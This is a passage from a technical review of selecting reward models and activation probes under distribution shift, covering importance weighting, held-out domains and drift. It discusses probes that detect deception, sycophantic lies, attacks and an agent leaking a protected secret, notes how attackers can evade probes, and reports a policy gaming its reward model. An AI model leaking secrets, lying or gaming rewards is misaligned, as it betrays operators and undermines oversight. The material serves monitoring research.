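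Le and colleagues summarise each result with a net transfer score, which is the gain over the weak teacher on the new dataset minus any loss on the original one. SEAM gains 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful and loses 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its score is $9.95 - 15.67 = -5.72$. The score is useful to a developer who needs the reward model on both datasets. Someone who will use it only on data like Anthropic Helpful should ignore the loss on HelpSteer3, and would prefer SEAM.

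The published accuracies allow the same calculation for all 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and new dataset. If the developer always picks the method with the highest accuracy on the training dataset's test split, the regret averages 1.9 percentage points. Picking one of the four methods at random would give an average regret of 2.4 points, so in-distribution selection helps only a little.

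The two largest regrets both involve SEAM and Qwen models. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, selection by in-distribution accuracy picks ANCHOR, which has 56.8% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, while SEAM has 67.6%. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, it picks SEAM, which has 91.3% accuracy in distribution but only 55.1% on Anthropic Harmless, where ANCHOR has 65.0%.

### The remedy and its limits

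ANCHOR adds a penalty that keeps the reward model's last-layer activations close to those of the original pretrained model, to limit drift toward features peculiar to the training dataset. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of in-distribution gain, gain on new data and net transfer.

On new datasets alone, ANCHOR's record is more mixed. Le and colleagues compared each method with a large reward model trained on the new dataset's own labels, and ANCHOR came closest to that model in 11 of 24 cases. In the Qwen case with HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR was 2.6 points worse than the weak teacher. Neither a stronger penalty nor a penalty on the middle layers fixed this. The weakest penalty they tried generally worked best, so the best strength may be below the range they tested.

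ANCHOR fell short of the reward models trained on the new dataset's labels by an average of 5.45 points. Training on the old dataset's original labels instead of the weak teacher's would have reduced the shortfall only to 5.22 points, so almost all of it came from the change of dataset. The datasets differ in several ways, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Le and colleagues also used the Llama reward models, except those trained with SEAM, to choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses. When the training data came from HelpSteer3, the naive method picked the top response 45.2% of the time, the confidence method 47.1% and ANCHOR 48.9%. The three methods rank in the same order by pairwise accuracy on UltraFeedback, but on HelpSteer3 itself the naive method was more accurate than the confidence method.

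### More evidence from reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare held-out scores with the results of reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A change of prompts cannot explain this poor match, because they measured accuracy on preference examples for the same prompts that they used in training.

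They explain that some of the reward model's mistakes help. In the simple policy with one parameter per response, the gradient for each response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% and a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the gradient is $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ for the best response and $0.3 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre response first, and can stay there for a long time.

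A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 removes this detour, but ordinary accuracy still counts the score as an error whenever the mediocre response is compared with a worse one. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not count a ranking error if all the worse responses in the example score below the policy's average. They define regret as the percentage of the best reward model's gain that the developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy usually gave lower regret and higher correlations than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

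*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a justification before choosing between two responses. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. RRM-32B more often picked the right response for the wrong reason, for example because that response contained a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, it did this in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

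Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the justification also matched a reference. Across seven reward models, this stricter score correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of this gap comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The stricter score still correlates more strongly on all three benchmarks, but with only six reward models the difference could be due to chance.

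Some studies find that ordinary accuracy also agrees well with policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on its own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60% of the variance in the trained policies' ratings, compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

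In both cases, the same researchers built the benchmark and chose the measure of policy quality. The good agreement may therefore show that accuracy predicts policy quality when the validation data test the same abilities as the final evaluation. It is weaker evidence that either benchmark would predict results on other tasks.

### Why best-of-n sampling is easier to predict

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so compressing the differences between them does not change which response it selects. Accuracy also measures only this order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

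Best-of-n sampling also stays close to the original policy, with a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 for 16 responses. In the earlier example where longer responses were better up to a point, best-of-16 sampling by length raises the average length by 1.77 standard deviations, while quality peaks at 2.5. Reinforcement learning can continue past that peak. With best-of-n, the developer can also sample the candidate responses before selecting a reward model, which isn't possible in reinforcement learning because of policy-induced shift.

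Finally, the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the initial policy, the number of steps and the choice of checkpoint. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, these factors left only 1.2 points between the best and worst of the nine sound, matched reward models after PPO. The same nine differed by 5.8 points in best-of-16 sampling, so there were much larger differences to predict from benchmark scores.

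## Selection methods that allow for the difference

A developer who expects deployment to differ from the validation data can reweight the validation examples, hold out whole domains, or collect labels from deployment. All three methods require extra data or add noise, and ordinary validation may work well enough when the shift is mild.

### How far ordinary tuning carries over

In Lawal and colleagues' engineering benchmark, settings tuned on the training distribution beat the defaults in 59% of cases on test data from that distribution, in 58% under a mild shift and in 49% under a hard shift.

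The 49% figure combines large effects in both directions. For one method, selecting on validation data usually replaced the default kernel, the function that determines how predictions behave away from the training data. The new kernel made the method's score 419% worse on ship turbine data and 60% better on building heating data. In both cases, the deployment inputs lay outside the training range, where validation data could not test the kernel.

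Lawal and colleagues validated without weights, so their results don't show whether weighting would have improved selection under the mild shift.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Suppose the developer has labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Importance-weighted cross-validation gives more weight to validation examples that are more common in deployment. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the method to a 2007 paper by Sugiyama and co-authors. If the inputs have density $v(x)$ in validation and $q(x)$ in deployment, the leave-one-out version is

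$$\hat R_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_{-i}(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{v(x)},$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the model fitted without example $i$. The developer computes $\hat R_w$ for every candidate and picks the lowest. With fixed probes and a separate validation set, $f$ replaces $f_{-i}$.

The weights remove the bias because $v(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_V[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)] = \iint \frac{q(x)}{v(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,v(x)\,dy\,dx = \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dy\,dx = R_Q(f).$$

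The last step requires $p(y\mid x)$ to be the same in validation and deployment, which is the covariate shift assumption. The cancellation also requires $v(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$, so every input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in validation.

If 90% of validation prompts are short and 10% are long, but deployment has equal shares of each, short prompts get a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and long ones get a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

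| Probe | Error on short prompts | Error on long prompts | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate | Estimate with weights capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% |

Ordinary validation selects A, while the weighted estimate equals the deployment error and selects B. If the validation data had contained no long prompts, as with the Gemini probes, reweighting could not have revealed the problem.

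Developers usually have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from validation inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $p/(1-p)$. Kimura and Hino warn that all such estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

### The cost in effective sample size

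A weighted average is noisier than an ordinary one because a few examples can dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_V[w(x)^2]} .$$

In the example with short and long prompts, 1,000 validation examples are worth 360.

For a shift in many features, suppose the inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, and deployment moves their mean from zero to $m$. The weight is $w(x) = \exp(m^\top x - |m|^2/2)$, and its mean square in validation is

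$$\mathbb{E}_V[w(x)^2] = \exp(2|m|^2 - |m|^2) = \exp(|m|^2).$$

With $|m| = 2$, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$, from 2,000 examples to about 37. Half of all deployment inputs lie more than two standard deviations from the validation mean in the direction of the shift, but only about 46 of the 2,000 validation examples do.

Small shifts add up across dimensions. If each of 4,096 activations moves by 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in any single activation, then $|m|^2 = 4{,}096 \times 0.0025 = 10.24$ and the factor is about 28,000. At that factor, 2,000 examples would be worth less than one example.

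When the weights are this uneven, a typical sample contains none of the examples with very large weights, so the estimated error is usually too low and occasionally far too high. This may explain why weighted estimates consistently fell below the true error in experiments by Kouw and Loog, cited by Kimura and Hino.

Lawal and colleagues used weights to calibrate prediction intervals and lost much of their effective sample size, even when the shift depended on one variable. Under the mild shift, it fell from about 590 to 172 on one large dataset and to 130 on another. Better estimates of the weights would not have solved the problem. On concrete-strength data, the exact weights gave an effective sample size of 28, compared with 38 for the estimated weights.

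The effective sample size can be large even when the distributions do not overlap. When every deployment concrete specimen was older than every training specimen, the estimated weights still gave an effective sample size of 60, compared with 73 without a shift. The effective sample size depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so it can be high even if all of them are tiny. Since the true weights average 1 over the validation distribution, an average far below 1 is a warning that part of the deployment distribution is missing from the validation data.

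A developer can reduce the noise by calculating weights from a few features, such as the length and language of a prompt. Instead of the original covariate-shift assumption, the developer must then assume that each candidate has the same average loss in validation and deployment among prompts of the same length and language. A probe that fails on a new style of short prompt would violate this assumption.

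### Truncated and flattened weights

Capping the weights reduces noise but adds some bias. In the earlier example, a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size from 360 to 723. The estimate for probe A is then 7% instead of the true 16%, but the developer still picks B.

Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives. One divides $q(x)$ by a mixture of the two densities, $(1-\lambda)v(x) + \lambda q(x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. The other raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The off-policy correction for reward models combined both.

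For the Gaussian shift, $w(x)^\lambda$ is the correct weight for a shift of $\lambda m$, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate. The developer is therefore selecting for a distribution partway between validation and deployment. With 2,000 examples and $|m|^2 = 10.24$, the effective sample sizes are as follows.

| Power $\lambda$ | Share of the shift corrected | Effective sample size |
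|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 1,055 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 155 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 6 |
| 1 | all | 0.07 |

Correcting half of the shift leaves a usable sample here, but correcting three quarters does not. Whether a partial correction picks the right candidate depends on how much correction it takes to change the ranking.

The best power depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, including the noise and the error of the weights. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a weighted least-squares model for each power on a grid and average the models instead of choosing one. They set each model's share using an estimate of deployment error. They prove that if the linear model is only an approximation, the average does asymptotically as well as the best possible combination of these fits. The theorem requires bounded weights, which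 excludes even the Gaussian shift. It also requires a fixed number of features smaller than the number of examples, so it doesn't cover a probe with 4,000 activations fitted to 500 prompts.

### When weighting is unnecessary

If the model can represent the true relation exactly, importance weights add only noise. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove this for kernel ridge regression, which includes ordinary ridge regression. As the sample grows, the fit converges to the best approximation under the weighted input distribution. That approximation is the true function under any weights if the model class contains it, and otherwise depends on the weights.

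Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, the model is a straight line, and the mean of $x$ moves from 0 in training to 2 in deployment, with variance 1 in both. The best line is $y = 1$ for training and $y = 4x - 3$ for deployment. In deployment, the training line has an expected squared error of 34, compared with 2 for the deployment line. Weighting is valuable here, although it divides the effective sample size by 55. Gogolashvili and colleagues also show that capped weights can converge faster than the true weights if the developer chooses the cap well.

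Under covariate shift and squared error, a candidate that matches the true relation between inputs and labels is the best one on every input distribution, so ordinary validation will find it with enough data. Importance weights matter when every candidate is wrong on some inputs and different candidates are wrong on different inputs, which is probably the usual situation with linear probes.

### Holding out whole domains

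A developer who has no deployment inputs can still test how well each design transfers between known domains, such as types of deception or kinds of agent task. The method requires labelled data from several domains:

1. Leave out one domain and train every candidate design on the others.
2. Measure each design on the domain left out.
3. Repeat for every domain and average the results.
4. Choose the design with the best average and refit it on all the data.

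Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a probe on all the known domains except one, tests it on that one, and averages the scores after each domain has been left out once. Each round fits a different probe, so the method selects a design, such as a layer and a penalty, rather than a particular fitted probe. If the known domains and the deployment domain are independent draws from one population of domains, the average score is an unbiased estimate of how the design would do on a new domain when trained on one fewer than the number of known domains. The method doesn't require covariate shift, in which the relation between activations and labels is the same in every domain.

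The assumption about the population is hard to check and can easily fail. It would have failed in the truthfulness experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, where probes that transferred well between kinds of factual statement were poor at detecting sycophantic lies. Attackers who look for prompts that the probe misses also break it.

The number of domains limits how precisely two designs can be compared. If the difference in their AUROC varies across domains with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average difference over six domains has a standard error of about 0.02, however many examples each domain contains.

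As Lawal and colleagues recount, a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed that the way researchers select models could dominate the results of benchmarks comparing how well training methods generalise to new domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same selection procedure for every method, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised algorithms. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without its method of model selection.

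### A nested design for an agent probe

If a design is chosen for having the best average score over held-out domains, that score is an optimistic estimate of its performance, because the same score was used to choose it. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, avoids this by holding out scenarios at two levels. The paper's probe predicts whether an AI agent is about to reveal a secret, such as a deploy token, that its operator has told it to protect. Another agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the first agent's input, before that agent writes anything.

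To test a probe, Raghav leaves out one of six scenarios in an outer loop. An inner split then holds out one of the other five and uses it to choose among 17 layers. This selects the layer by how well the probe transfers to an unfamiliar scenario, and the test scenario has no influence on the choice. If related episodes appear in several scenarios, the training data exclude those that also appear in a held-out scenario.

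The score compares a call that leaks the secret only with other calls from the same scenario and round. Without this restriction, a probe that only recognised early rounds would look useful, because leaks tend to happen early. With this score, the AUROC on held-out scenarios was 0.96 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for gpt-oss-20b.

Cross-validation with all scenarios mixed together gave slightly lower scores, 0.93 and 0.88, than testing on unfamiliar scenarios. All six scenarios share a template, so an unfamiliar one differs little from the rest and is not as hard as one would expect. The mixed procedure also compares scores from different fitted probes within one group, which can lower its AUROC. Later test episodes reused the same scenarios, so they don't measure how well the probe would do on a different kind of task.

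With few positive examples, the choice of layer can be unstable. The Qwen data contained 66 leaks, with only six in one scenario. Raghav chose layers for the final probes using random groups of related episodes instead of whole scenarios, and three splits gave layers 48, 16 and 48. Raghav then averaged the standardised scores of the three probes instead of picking one, and the averaged score had an AUROC of 0.98 on the test episodes.

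### A small labelled sample from deployment

A developer who has labels from deployment doesn't need to assume anything about the shift. The developer draws random deployment inputs, labels them and compares the candidates on the same examples. The guarantees for a fixed list of candidates then apply with $V = Q$.

Suppose two probes disagree on 15% of inputs and their error rates differ by 5 percentage points. The better probe alone is right on 10% of inputs, and the worse one alone on 5%. If $a$ is the share of disagreements and $d$ the difference in error, the sample size that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

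$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{a-d^2}{d^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.15-0.0025}{0.0025} \approx 460 .$$

If the error rates are 10% and 15% and the developer scores each probe on its own sample, the same test takes about 680 examples per probe, or 1,360 in total.

Only the examples where the two probes disagree affect the comparison, so the developer can run both probes on unlabelled traffic and label just those examples, roughly 70 out of 460.

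Selection also requires less evidence than a significance test. If one probe is 5 points more accurate than another and they disagree on about 15 of 100 random examples, the chance of picking the worse probe is roughly 10%. The expected regret is then 10% of 5 points, or half a point.

Labelled deployment examples may be more useful for training than for selection. For Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, training on data like the test data helped far more than selecting among existing probes.

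The deployment distribution for a reward model does not exist until the developer uses the model to train a policy. The developer could briefly train a policy with each candidate reward model and collect comparisons of that policy's responses, but longer training may produce different responses.

### When positive examples are rare

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 460 prompts has a 37% chance of containing any attacks. An existing monitor may have found most of the attacks a developer already knows about, and those attacks would then overrepresent the kinds that monitor can detect.

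Developers can also compare two probes by labelling only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose each probe flags the top 1% of a million prompts. The developer looks only at the prompts that exactly one probe flagged and counts the attacks each probe caught. Attacks that both probes catch or both miss don't affect the comparison, so the developer can tell which probe detects more attacks without knowing the total number. If there are too many disagreements to label, a random sample of them will do.

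With ten positive examples and many negative ones, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05 under the Gaussian model. A developer must decide whether to use the ten for training or validation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used them all for training. They fixed the layer and penalty in advance and used no validation set for their main results.

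The experiments covered spam detection on Gemma-2-9b and dishonesty detection on Llama-3.3-70B, with one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each class. The gains below are averages over the five best probe designs.

| Test data | Gain in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 0.045 | +9.3 points |
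| Dishonest answers | 0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam text messages, probe trained on emails | 0.012 | −3.1 points |

The benefit mostly disappeared when the type of message changed. A developer who chose between the two training sets by detection rate on emails would have picked the one that did worse on text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse. Some of the generated messages were very similar to each other. Using synthetic positives in a validation set carries a related risk, since they could favour probes that recognise the generator's style.

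In an appendix, the paper describes tuning the penalty on a separate, balanced set of examples, whose positives are not included in the reported number of positive examples. A developer with only ten positive examples could not tune the penalty this way.

### Deployment data that drift

If labelled deployment data arrive in batches, older batches reduce noise but may no longer describe current inputs. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data determine how far back to look. To compare two models, the method runs as follows:

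1. For each labelled example, subtract the second model's loss from the first's.
2. For every window of the $k$ most recent periods, compute the average difference $\hat\Delta_k$ and a noise bound $\hat\psi_k$, which is roughly a multiple of the standard error.
3. Estimate the bias of each window by comparing it with every shorter window $i$:

$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\Delta_k - \hat\Delta_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\Big)_+ ,$$

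where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.

4. Choose the window with the lowest $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$, and keep the model that has the lower loss in that window.

The method penalizes a long window only if its estimate differs from a shorter window's by more than noise can explain. In an invented example, a developer labels 100 prompts a week, the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the noise bound is two standard errors.

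| Window | Average difference | Noise bound | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 weeks | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 16 weeks | +0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The method uses the latest four weeks and picks the first model. An average over all 16 weeks would have picked the second, which was 10 points better during the first 12 weeks but has been worse since.

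For two models with a bounded loss, Han and colleagues prove that the regret in the current period is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\min_k\left\{\max_{j\,\in\,\text{window }k}|\Delta_j-\Delta_t| + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{B_k}} + \frac{1}{B_k}\right\},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the true difference between the models' risks in period $j$, $t$ is the current period, $B_k$ is the number of examples in the window, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the loss differences. Only drift in the difference between the models matters. If all inputs become harder for both models by the same amount, the method can keep using old data.

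With more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament in which they pair the models, keep the winner of each pair, and repeat until one remains. Their guarantee for the tournament is narrower. It covers squared error with bounded outcomes and predictions, and it assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same while the relation between inputs and outcome changes, which is the opposite of what importance weighting assumes.

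One experiment involved estimating the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifts slowly. Another involved predicting apartment prices in Dubai, where the market changes more abruptly.

| Validation window | Preprints, excess error (×1,000) | Apartment prices, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
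| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window avoided the large errors of very short and very long windows. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both datasets, but a developer wouldn't know in advance that 16 was a good choice. The experiments also dropped one term of the noise bound that the theory requires.

A monitor for rare attacks may get too few positive labels per period for this method to work. The guarantee covers only the latest period, so the developer must assume the next one will be similar. That assumption is weakest when the choice of model changes the data, as when attackers adapt to a new probe or a policy trains against a new reward model.
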